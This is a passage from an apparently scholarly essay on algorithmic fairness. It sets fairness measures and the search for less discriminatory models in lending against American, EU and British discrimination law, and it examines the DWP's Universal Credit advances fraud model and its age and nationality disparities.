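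Hellman instead compares each group's ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one. The ratio reflects how we weigh the two mistakes, and we should not weigh them differently for Black and White people. For our lender, the ratio is 40/10 = 4 in group A and 15/10 = 1.5 in group B, so the lender seems to give group A more benefit of the doubt.

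Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. The ratio also depends on who is in the group, so it can differ between groups even if the lender uses the same formula and pass mark for everyone. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, especially towards a group that was mistreated in the past. The data may be biased, or the model may be adding to an earlier injustice.

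Hellman would prefer to remedy the disparity with a more accurate model, which might use race to decide what other information to consider. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among White defendants but not among Black ones. Hellman argues that American law allows this use of race more often than people assume, but the federal government has since become much more hostile to any use of race. Under EU and British law, a lender that used ethnic origin this way would probably be discriminating directly against anyone whose score fell as a result.

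Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. In the paper's example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The table shows what happens if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

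| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so it is hard to call it unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it fails predictive parity and error-rate balance, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Hedden tests eleven proposed criteria and rules out all except calibration.

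One reply to the coin example is that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023) presents this argument in *People are not coins*, which summarises a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The room someone is in does not affect which coin they hold, but discrimination can affect their wages, savings and credit record. Hedden concedes that the example is unrealistic and replies that one fair algorithm with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness does not always require equal ones. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates in a particular setting, such as one where past discrimination has shaped the data.

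Others doubt that even calibration is necessary. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we don't ordinarily think an uncalibrated hiring process must be unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Calibration is not sufficient. Suppose our lender ignored all individual information about group B and gave everyone in it a score of 60%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the group would repay. With a pass mark of 70%, the lender would refuse all 600 good payers in group B. So a lender whose only defence is calibration has not shown that it treated anyone in group B properly.

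Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but are not proof of it. In a European court, that evidence may shift the burden of proof to the lender. Hedden's argument would then help the lender explain the gap, but the lender would still have to show that its model resembles the coin reader in having relevant information and reliable outcomes.

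### A measure for European courts

Because EU law sets no measure of disparity, judges decide case by case whom to compare and which statistics to admit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call this approach "contextual equality". They value its flexibility but warn that it could let organisations choose whatever fairness measure suits them best. They propose conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence, which judges would interpret.

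A group suffers demographic disparity if it makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved. Group B makes up 400 of the lender's 600 refusals (67%) but only 600 of its 1,400 approvals (43%). The conditional version repeats this comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as their level of debt.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
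| Group B, approved | 360 of 400 | 240 of 600 |
| Group B's share of approvals | 33% | 75% |
| Group B's share of refusals | 33% | 75% |

The disparity disappears when applicants with the same level of debt are compared. In both groups, the lender approves 90% of people with low debt and 40% of people with high debt. Group B has a lower overall approval rate because more of its members have high debt. If a gap had remained at each level of debt, the lender would have had to find another explanation. The calculation uses only applications and decisions, so nobody has to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid.

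The measured disparity depends heavily on which factors the lender holds constant. If the lender compared only applicants from universities with similar default rates, the disparity might vanish because the comparison would treat the disputed variable as a legitimate reason for the difference. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that bases new recruits' pay on their past salaries. This may discriminate indirectly, because it carries the gender pay gap into the new job. Comparing only men and women with the same past salary would hide that effect. The lender therefore has to defend each factor it holds constant, and should also publish the unadjusted figures.

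Conditional demographic disparity helps establish whether there is a disadvantage that needs justifying, but it cannot show that the justification succeeds. In our example, high debt explains the gap, but the lender still has to prove that refusing people with high debt is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

### Defending the choice of measure

An organisation that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its model look fair. Our lender, for example, could advertise its two equal figures of 90% and leave out the gap in approvals. An organisation should therefore choose its main measure before testing the model, and justify that choice by the aim of the decision and the harm a mistake would do.

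Which measure to use depends on the setting. Smola and Smola suggest that criminal courts may have most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to equalise selection rates. Bell and colleagues use the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The main harm there is overlooking a pupil who needs help, so the school should compare how often this happens in each group. For a lender, refusing someone who would have repaid is an obvious harm, so the false negative rate is a sensible main measure. Approving someone who will default also does harm, even though the applicant wanted the loan, so the false positive rate matters too.

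Different stages of the legal test also call for different figures. Selection rates, with or without conditions, help show whether a group is at a disadvantage. The accuracy of approvals is evidence that the model suits its aim. At the balance stage, a British court would also want to know how many creditworthy people the lender refuses and what happens to them.

No single index can replace these figures. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) proposes an "Objective Fairness Index" based on the legal idea that an accurate, relevant test does not discriminate. For each group, it subtracts wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals and divides by the number of applicants. The lender scores (80 − 80)/1,000 = 0 in group A and (60 − 60)/1,000 = 0 in group B, so the index shows no bias. But it would also show none if the lender wrongly refused 300 people in group B and wrongly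 approved 300 others, because the mistakes would cancel out even though the people refused would not benefit from the others' loans.

A defensible statement from our lender might read: "We compare the share of good payers we refuse, because denying them a loan is the main harm our model can do. We estimate this share at 10% in both groups. Our approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for group B, and we estimate that 15 of those points would remain even if our error rates were equal." The lender would also have to explain how it estimated repayment among the people it refused and how its staff recorded late payments. If staff recorded late payments more harshly for group B, a court could reject every figure in the statement except the 20-point gap in approval rates.

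## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that calls its model necessary is claiming that no model with a smaller disparity would serve its aim. The lender can test this claim by training other models and comparing their results.

Our lender's model is right about 1,720 of its 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 86%. Accuracy doesn't depend on whom the 280 mistakes affect, so another model might be equally accurate but make its mistakes about different people. Computer scientists use the term *model multiplicity* when many models have about the same accuracy but differ in whom they refuse. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiplicity arises whenever a model falls short of the best accuracy the data allow. A developer can produce these models by changing the random seed, the sample of past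 borrowers or the list of inputs.

Some researchers conclude that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. If so, a lender cannot assume that a fairer model would be less accurate. But the disparity might be only slightly smaller, and an equally accurate model might be less profitable.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the lender trains a second model. The table compares it with the current model and with the version that drops the university variable. A good loan earns one unit of profit, and a default costs five units (the earlier examples assumed four).

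| | Current model | Second model | Without the university variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 800 (720 repay) | 780 (710 repay) | 800 (720 repay) |
| Approved in group B | 600 (540 repay) | 640 (560 repay) | 640 (570 repay) |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Borrowers who default | 140 | 150 | 150 |
| Profit in units | 560 | 520 | 540 |

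The second model makes ten more good loans and ten more bad ones, so its accuracy is unchanged, but profit falls by 7%. The version without the university variable is more accurate than the current model but earns less.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) therefore uses a stricter test than accuracy. An alternative passes only if it wrongly refuses no larger a share of good payers than the current model and wrongly approves no larger a share of non-payers. The second model fails because it reduces wrongful refusals from 10% to 9.3% but raises wrongful approvals from 23.3% to 25%. This test protects the lender's profit, but it can be too strict. A model that made a hundred more good loans and one more bad loan would also fail, although the lender would earn far more. Lenders can avoid this problem by comparing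 the models' profits directly.

The choice of disparity measure matters too. The second model narrows the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 14, but the share of good payers refused changes from 10% in both groups to 11.3% in group A and 6.7% in group B. If the lender had chosen that share as its main measure, the second model would be more discriminatory than the first.

American authorities disagree about how well an alternative must perform compared with the current model. According to Black and colleagues, some courts have required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC once suggested "comparably effective". One early appeals court held that avoiding some administrative expense did not justify discrimination. In cases against the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named alternatives that would have cost the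 lenders interest revenue. But under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading, the 7% drop in profit from the current model's 560 to the alternative's 520 would probably defeat the claim.

Adopting the second model would not make the lender legally safe either. Its ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule, but the remaining gap is almost seven standard errors. Watkins, McKenna and Chen point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the rule.

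A European lender would have to show that it needs the extra 40 units, which would be hard if it aims only to keep its losses bearable. A British court would then weigh the twenty more good payers who get loans in group B against the ten who lose them in group A and the ten extra defaults. Dropping the university variable looks better on almost every count, because it gives loans to thirty more good payers in group B, takes none from good payers in group A, and costs half as much. A court would have more reason to criticise the lender for keeping that variable than for rejecting the second model.

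### How to run the search

1. State the aim as a number, such as profit per 2,000 applicants, and be ready to defend it. Every extra requirement rules out some candidates, and Black and colleagues warn that a company could add requirements until no alternative is left.
2. Set the tolerated loss before seeing any results. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show that the number of eligible models grows very quickly as the tolerance increases. They advise companies to choose the largest loss their business can accept, and to expect the chosen model to use all of it.
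3. Vary the inputs, the outcome the model predicts, the pass mark and the training method. Black and colleagues report that models of American tax audits had a smaller disparity when they predicted how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud. A lender could similarly predict the amount it will lose.
4. Plot each candidate's performance against its disparity, and discard any candidate that another one beats on both. The candidates that remain form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which the lender can reduce the disparity only by accepting worse performance.
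5. Test the best candidates on fresh data that played no part in training or choosing them.
6. Record every candidate, the reason for rejecting it, and the reason for ending the search.

A small organisation can start by comparing a few standard types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) does this with American mortgage data from 2021. It suggests this "minimum viable" search as a cheap complement or alternative to adjusting the settings of a single type of model. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination.

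A dispute at Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, shows why it should be settled early how much loss of performance is acceptable. Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model, which turned out to approve Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and varied its training settings. It treated models as equally good if they fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure, and several of these had a smaller disparity. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", and the two sides never agreed. According to Black and colleagues, the work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

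The monitor's rule is easy to apply, but it treats uncertainty about whether a model is worse as if the difference didn't matter. A model near the bottom of the margin probably is worse. The margin is also widest when data are scarce, so a lender with little data would have to accept a larger loss than one with plenty.

### When to stop

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a lender can stop searching. The rule addresses critics' complaint that these searches could go on forever, since the next model might always be a little fairer. The lender sets a value on a one-point reduction in disparity and a cost for training another model, and stops when the expected gain from one more model no longer covers that cost.

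The lender does not know the expected gain, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most:

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The figure 0.05 means that the limit holds with 95% confidence, however often the lender checks it. A better model can at most eliminate the gap, so we multiply this chance by the smallest gap found so far. If that gap is 14 points, the limits are:

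After 100 models: 7.4% × 14 = 1.0 point

After 1,000 models: 1.0% × 14 = 0.14 points

The lender could show this calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. The limit is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that any better model would have no disparity. Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. After about 60 models, the true gain from each additional one was only hundredths of a percent. They estimate each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

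Real lenders will probably see different figures. Hays and colleagues trained their models on samples drawn from only 3,000 records, while a credit company may have millions. With more data, each model costs more to train, and retraining probably changes the results less. The calculation also covers only retraining the same model, and no amount of retraining with the university variable would show a lender what happens without it.

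### How far a search can go

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when differing base rates make a gap in approval rates unavoidable. With perfect foresight, our lender would approve the 800 good payers in group A and the 600 in group B, and earn 1,400 units. The most profitable way to equalise approvals would be to refuse 200 good payers in group A, which would leave 1,200 units. Their theorem implies that if a model earns 1,200 units or less, as our lender's does at 560, some other decision rule has equal approval rates and earns at least as much, provided the lender may decide some cases at random.

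The lender therefore cannot blame its whole approval gap on the base rates. But the theorem covers every possible way of sorting the applicants, including ways that require knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be unavailable or hard to find. The tests by Bell and colleagues in the previous section have the same weakness.

Finding the least discriminatory model can also take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also prove that a program with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the best answer. A lender could therefore fairly say that it cannot find the least discriminatory model, but this would not excuse it for missing a much better one.

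Gillis and colleagues developed a program for simple scoring formulas that add up weighted inputs. It searches all such formulas and either returns a less discriminatory one or proves that none exists. Such a proof would help a lender defend its formula, though a claimant could still propose a different type of model.

A lender is unlikely to find a much fairer model by luck. Dai and colleagues found that models picked at random from a set of equally accurate models were much less fair than the fairest ones in the set. But they define the set so broadly that ordinary training might never produce some of the models in it. The gap between a random model and the fairest one a lender could build may therefore be smaller than they found.

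### Gains that disappear on new data

A lender that tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the smallest disparity is partly selecting for luck. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) compare this with p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives a striking result. Using mortgage data from Boston, they trained four types of model with software designed to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women. They divided the data into training and test sets in ten ways. Logistic regression had the largest average gap of the four, at 20%, but on its luckiest division the gap was only 6.7%, which made it look like the fairest.

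The researchers' second experiment used different areas of Boston. A logistic regression model had a gap of 8.7% in the area where they trained it and 30.6% in another. Testing on new data from the same population would not have revealed this problem, so a lender that expands into a new region has to measure the gap again. The researchers recommend registering fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis.

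Courts face a harder version of this problem. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone in the newer data that the court uses to measure disparity. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously. By trial, the claimant may have seen all the data, leaving no fresh data to test the proposed alternative on. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should ask whether the alternative can "reasonably" be expected to perform well in future. For example, a court should be wary of a complex neural network that narrowly beats a simple formula on data both sides have seen.

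Two models may also look identical when the lender chooses between them, and only later applications may show that the one it rejected would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the lender's past conduct by the data it had at the time. But a court deciding which model the lender should use in future would get better predictions from all the data.

Some reductions in the gap between groups persist on new data. Laufer and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one dataset and checked it on another. With American income data, the gap fell by about 4.5 points for decision trees and about one point for random forests, compared with the average of the 100 models. The random forests also performed slightly better. With a much smaller German credit dataset, they found no significant reduction. Hays and colleagues reported a spread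 of about 20% between the most and least discriminatory models in many of their tests, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. That spread overstates the improvement a lender can expect, because most lenders do not start with the worst model.

### What an outsider can find

An American claimant usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but she rarely has the lender's data or computers. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training only small models and using the results to estimate what large ones can achieve. The estimate relies on a *scaling law*, a formula that describes how performance changes as a model gets larger and learns from more data.

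The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the lender's model and training set. She would not need the model itself, which companies often protect as a trade secret. She trains small models that give different weight to accuracy and to equal approval rates, and plots their Pareto frontier. She then fits the formula to these points to calculate the frontier for models as large as the lender's. If the lender's model is far from that frontier, a less discriminatory model with equal performance should exist.

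Estimating the formula's seven unknown constants will probably take more than seven small models, although seven are enough in principle. In their experiments, the researchers trained about 300 models for each frontier and found that several sets of constants could fit the same points. They used only synthetic data and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data.

Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the small models may miss the true frontier and the formula gives an upper limit on the error. If the estimate puts the lender's model far from the frontier, the true distance should be at least as large. This is reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold and the claimant has fitted it correctly. The lender could also object that the formula measures prediction error instead of profit. For now, the method looks more useful for persuading a judge to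 order the lender to disclose its model, as Cen and colleagues suggest, than for winning the case.

### Should the law require a search?

Black and colleagues argue that an American lender should have to search for alternatives before it uses a model with a disparate impact. Developers already compare many models for accuracy, so comparing their disparities too adds little work. A model is hardly "necessary", they say, if its owner could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. Under their proposal, a lender's business necessity defence would have to include proof that it had made such an effort. The claimant could still win by finding an alternative that the lender had missed.

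They accept that a company should not have to spend without limit. It should pay for any step that covers its own cost, such as collecting information that also improves accuracy, and follow methods that research has shown to work. It should spend more when the disparity is larger. Money already spent on a bad model should not justify keeping it.

The proposal has some historical support. Soon after *Griggs*, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Supreme Court suggested in 1975 that the claimant should have to show that one did, and Congress adopted that approach in 1991. The 1978 federal guidelines still expect employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the researchers concede that their reading of the law has not been widely adopted. They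 had hoped that federal agencies would impose the duty, but those agencies have since largely abandoned disparate impact. The debate matters less in Europe, where the lender already has to prove necessity.

A practical objection is that searching creates evidence against the lender. Watkins and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a bank that finds a less discriminatory model must use it, while a bank that never looks has nothing to disclose. This is partly an argument for a duty to search, because it would stop lenders from benefiting by not looking. But courts would have to interpret the search records fairly. In one test by Laufer and colleagues, the model that looked least discriminatory at selection still looked that way on new data only 37% of the time. An honest lender will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer.

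The most serious legal objection is that the lender must use data about race to choose between models. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Black and colleagues reply that the case concerned decisions about individual applicants, whereas a lender that compares models does not treat any applicant differently because of race. They also note that the case's constitutional rule does not apply directly to private companies. Their reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral rules chosen for their racial effect.

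On that view, a lender is in an awkward legal position if two models earn the same profit and it picks the one that approves more people in group B, because race may be its only reason for the choice.

In Europe, the advisory Dutch ruling on Breeze supports correcting an algorithm to help a disadvantaged group, but nobody in that case had been refused a loan as a result. If our lender adopted the second model, it would refuse at least ten good payers in group A whom the current model would approve. They could cite the Bulgarian electricity meter case and argue that the lender chose a neutral rule because of ethnic origin. The lender's best answer would be a record showing that it chose the model to remove a disadvantage it could not justify, and that it applied the same inputs and pass mark to everyone.

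## A published justification examined: the British benefit-fraud model

Organisations rarely publish their reasons for keeping a model that treats groups differently. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did so in July 2025 for a model used to look for fraud in requests for benefit advances. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports large disparities by age and nationality, but the department concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model.

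### What the model does

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to pay their bills until the first regular payment arrives. They have to repay the advance. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

The model learned from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score or know that the model picked the request. DWP also mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk, so that staff don't assume everything they see is suspicious.

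According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the department used to make every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests over 18 months.

DWP did not arrange its reasons by legal stage, but they fit the four-stage test.

| Stage | DWP's reason |
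|---|---|
| Aim | To prevent fraud and protect public money |
| Suitability | The model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as a random sample |
| Necessity | Doing nothing would let fraudsters steal, and checking everyone would burden all legitimate claimants |
| Balance | A person makes every decision, and the median delay for legitimate claimants whom the model refers is one day |

The aim is not in serious doubt, since courts readily accept fraud prevention.

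### The disparities

DWP measured how often the model referred people in each group, and how often those referrals were correct. It counted a referral as correct if an employee then refused payment. Each figure below is a ratio, so 2.27 means the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
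| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Only the figure of 0.97 does not differ significantly from 1. The figures for people over 65 need caution because this group makes up only 0.1% of the data and can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit.

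DWP says that age is the only protected characteristic it could measure. Claimants can skip its equality questions, and fewer than 70% of those the model rated high risk had answered them. The department is right that a low response rate could give a misleading result, but it still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" without any figures for sex, ethnicity or religion. Amnesty International complained to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

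The categories of couples and people with an illness only loosely match protected groups, because a couple may not be married and an illness may not amount to a disability. DWP therefore says nobody should use these figures as approximations for protected groups. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a press release from a civil liberties group, treats them as proxies for marital status and disability. Loose proxies can't prove discrimination, but they can show a department where to collect better data.

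### The outcome test

DWP judged each disparity by comparing how often the model referred a group with how often those referrals were correct. It called the result consistent if both rates were higher or both were lower.

This resembles the *outcome test*, which economists usually credit to Gary Becker and researchers often apply to police searches. If officers search one group on weaker evidence than another, their searches of that group should find contraband less often, so a lower success rate suggests a lower standard of suspicion. The test is easy to use because it needs data only on the people searched. Applied to DWP's model, it is a form of predictive parity, meaning that referrals should be correct equally often in each group.

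The outcome test uses only the right-hand column of the table, and its results often contradict DWP's verdicts. DWP rated the result for couples as "good" because both figures were below 1, but referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. This suggests that the model flags couples on weaker evidence. DWP also rated the result for people with an illness as "good", although their referrals were correct about half as often as those of people without one.

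For non-UK nationals, by contrast, the outcome test shows almost no difference, yet DWP listed nationality among the inconsistencies it hoped to reduce. DWP also described the accuracy of referrals for non-UK nationals as equivalent in one paragraph and reduced in another.

DWP's approach makes more sense when both figures are above 1. If the model were referring too many young people for checks, we would expect their referrals to be correct less often, but they were correct more often. When both figures are below 1, the model refers people from the group less often but is wrong about a larger share of those it does refer, so the lower referral rate is no reassurance to a couple waiting for money.

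### How averages can mislead

The outcome test can make a fair model look unfair because it uses the average for everyone referred, while the standard of suspicion shows only in the borderline cases. Economists call this well-known weakness the problem of infra-marginality. If organised fraudsters usually pose as single people, referrals of single people will include many blatant fakes, which raise the average for that group. The model could then apply the same standard to couples and still be correct about them less often. This is probably DWP's best explanation for the figure of 0.24, and it fits the department's repeated point that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances.

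The same weakness can hide unfairness. DWP has not published the numbers behind its ratio for nationality, so the ones below are invented.

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cases referred | 100 (50 correct) | 150 (75 correct) |
| Borderline cases referred | 100 (30 correct) | 50 (5 correct) |
| All referrals | 200 (80 correct) | 200 (80 correct) |
| Share correct | 40% | 40% |

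A ratio of 0.97 does not rule out a lower referral threshold for non-UK nationals. The model could refer borderline UK nationals when the chance of fraud is 30% and borderline non-UK nationals when it is only 10%, and referrals could still be correct equally often in both groups overall.

DWP could check whether the model applies a stricter standard to non-UK nationals by comparing how often referrals that only just reached the cutoff were fraudulent in each group. It could also use the random sample of low-risk requests that it already sends to staff. If requests just below the cutoff turned out to be fraudulent much more often for UK nationals than for others, the standard for non-UK nationals would be stricter.

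Another difficulty is that "correct" means only that an employee refused payment, so a legitimate claimant who cannot produce the right document might count as a correct referral. Hiding the score from staff stops them from just agreeing with the model, but they could still be harder on foreign claimants because they see the claim itself. If staff are biased, the same bias may have entered the past outcomes that the model learned from, and retraining on newer decisions might not remove it.

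### Is nationality a protected characteristic?

DWP states that the *Equality Act 2010* refers to nationality but that "it is not a protected characteristic". This is wrong in substance because section 9 defines race to include nationality, although the Act does not list nationality separately. "Non-UK nationals" can still count as a racial group even though they come from many countries, because under section 9 a racial group can consist of several distinct ones. The Act exempts some nationality rules that legislation or ministers impose, but DWP did not rely on that exemption in its assessment.

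The mistake matters because it makes the gap look like a technical problem. A model that refers one racial group 2.27 times as often as another puts that group at a disadvantage, and the department should expect to have to justify it. The gap also counts as "notable" under DWP's own threshold, which covers any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25.

If the model used nationality as an input, the discrimination would probably be direct, and DWP could not defend it as proportionate. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, looked into this and decided on 6 August 2026 to take no further action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that IMA officials visited the department and saw classified information, which assured them that nationality "or similar" was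 not a risk factor in the model.

This is useful evidence for DWP, because the IMA saw material that the department's critics have not. It makes direct discrimination less likely. But leaving out nationality does not prevent indirect discrimination, because other inputs can still produce the gap. The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects were not at increased risk of disadvantage, but it did not discuss the 2.27 figure in its published decision. That figure covers all non-UK nationals, so the model might refer EU citizens less often than other foreigners. Or the IMA might not have counted a referral as a disadvantage if a legitimate claimant was eventually paid.

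### How much fraud does it stop?

The figure of 2.9 is DWP's main evidence of suitability. DWP calculated it by dividing the share of the model's referrals that were correct by the share of fraudulent requests in a control sample. According to its annex, DWP built this sample by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

If that means half of each, the figure of 2.9 cannot be right. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that are fraudulent and l the share of low-risk ones. The fraudulent share of the whole sample would then be (h + l)/2, and h divided by this is at most 2, even if no low-risk request is fraudulent. DWP may instead have sampled the same percentage of each type, or it may have weighted the results. Either would make 2.9 possible, but the department should say which it did.

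The ratio also doesn't measure how often the model is right. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, which is at most 7.5% of the money it paid out. If 7.5% of the control sample was fraudulent, about 22% of the model's referrals were correct, and the rest were legitimate claimants. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of people. DWP could replace it with the real figure, but it withholds the scale of the model's use.

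The savings are small. The model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior civil servant to the MPs who examine public spending. Staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests it flagged. Trendall calculates that the savings come to at most about £1.6 million a year, and reports that DWP would not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

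Schofield adds that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraud. This is plausible, because people who expect a check may not try to cheat, but the model is only one of those controls. His estimates are also too uncertain to show a recent fall in fraud. They range from £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, around when DWP introduced the model, and from £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. He acknowledges that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

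A court would probably still find the model suitable, because it does better than chance. The modest savings matter more at the balance stage.

### Alternatives that DWP did not discuss

DWP's argument on necessity is its weakest. The department compares the model with doing nothing and with checking everyone, but almost any targeted system would look reasonable next to those two. DWP's transparency record has a field for alternatives considered, where the department wrote that its other fraud controls are "complementary rather than alternatives to the tool".

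DWP could have tested several milder options, such as removing inputs that widen the nationality gap but add little accuracy, raising the cutoff so that the model referred fewer borderline cases, or trying a short list of simple rules. It could even have considered a separate, higher cutoff for older claimants, since British law lets an organisation justify direct age discrimination. Referrals of people aged 55 to 65 were correct so much less often that referring fewer of them would probably have let little fraud through.

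DWP said that retraining could reduce the mismatches between referrals and outcomes, which suggests that a less discriminatory alternative may have been available. DWP could reply that nobody knew whether retraining would work. It also noted that an effective model whose two ratios always match may be impossible, but the legal test requires only a smaller disparity, if one is achievable.

The delay in retraining the model also counts against DWP. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office reported in July 2023 that DWP was running weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. Two years later, DWP was still promising to retrain the model.

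### Who bears the cost?

DWP's best argument on the question of balance is that the model spares most people the burden of a check, while the old system required every claimant to attend an appointment. No group can be worse off than when DWP checked all its members. Stopping a wrong payment can also spare a claimant from having to repay it later.

The remaining burden falls unevenly. The model referred 55-to-65-year-olds 2.80 times as often as 35-to-44-year-olds, and a larger share of those referrals were mistakes. An applicant in the older group was therefore more than 2.80 times as likely to face a mistaken referral. For non-UK nationals, the corresponding figure is at least about 2.27. Human review can stop a mistaken referral from becoming a refusal, but the person still has to go through the check.

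A one-day delay is probably minor for most people, but because the figure is a median, half of these claimants could have waited much longer. Long waits matter because people ask for an advance when they need money soon. The figure also leaves out legitimate claimants whom staff wrongly refused. They can appeal or apply again, but DWP does not say how many do so or how often they succeed.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that the small savings make it questionable whether the model is proportionate. Big Brother Watch goes further and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. That demand is too broad as a general rule, because an unexplained disparity may have a good explanation, and pausing a fraud control could let more fraud through. It is more persuasive for this model, because a six-month pause for retraining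 would cost the department less than £1 million if the direct savings are the main benefit. To reject a pause, DWP would need evidence that the model deters much more fraud than it catches.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

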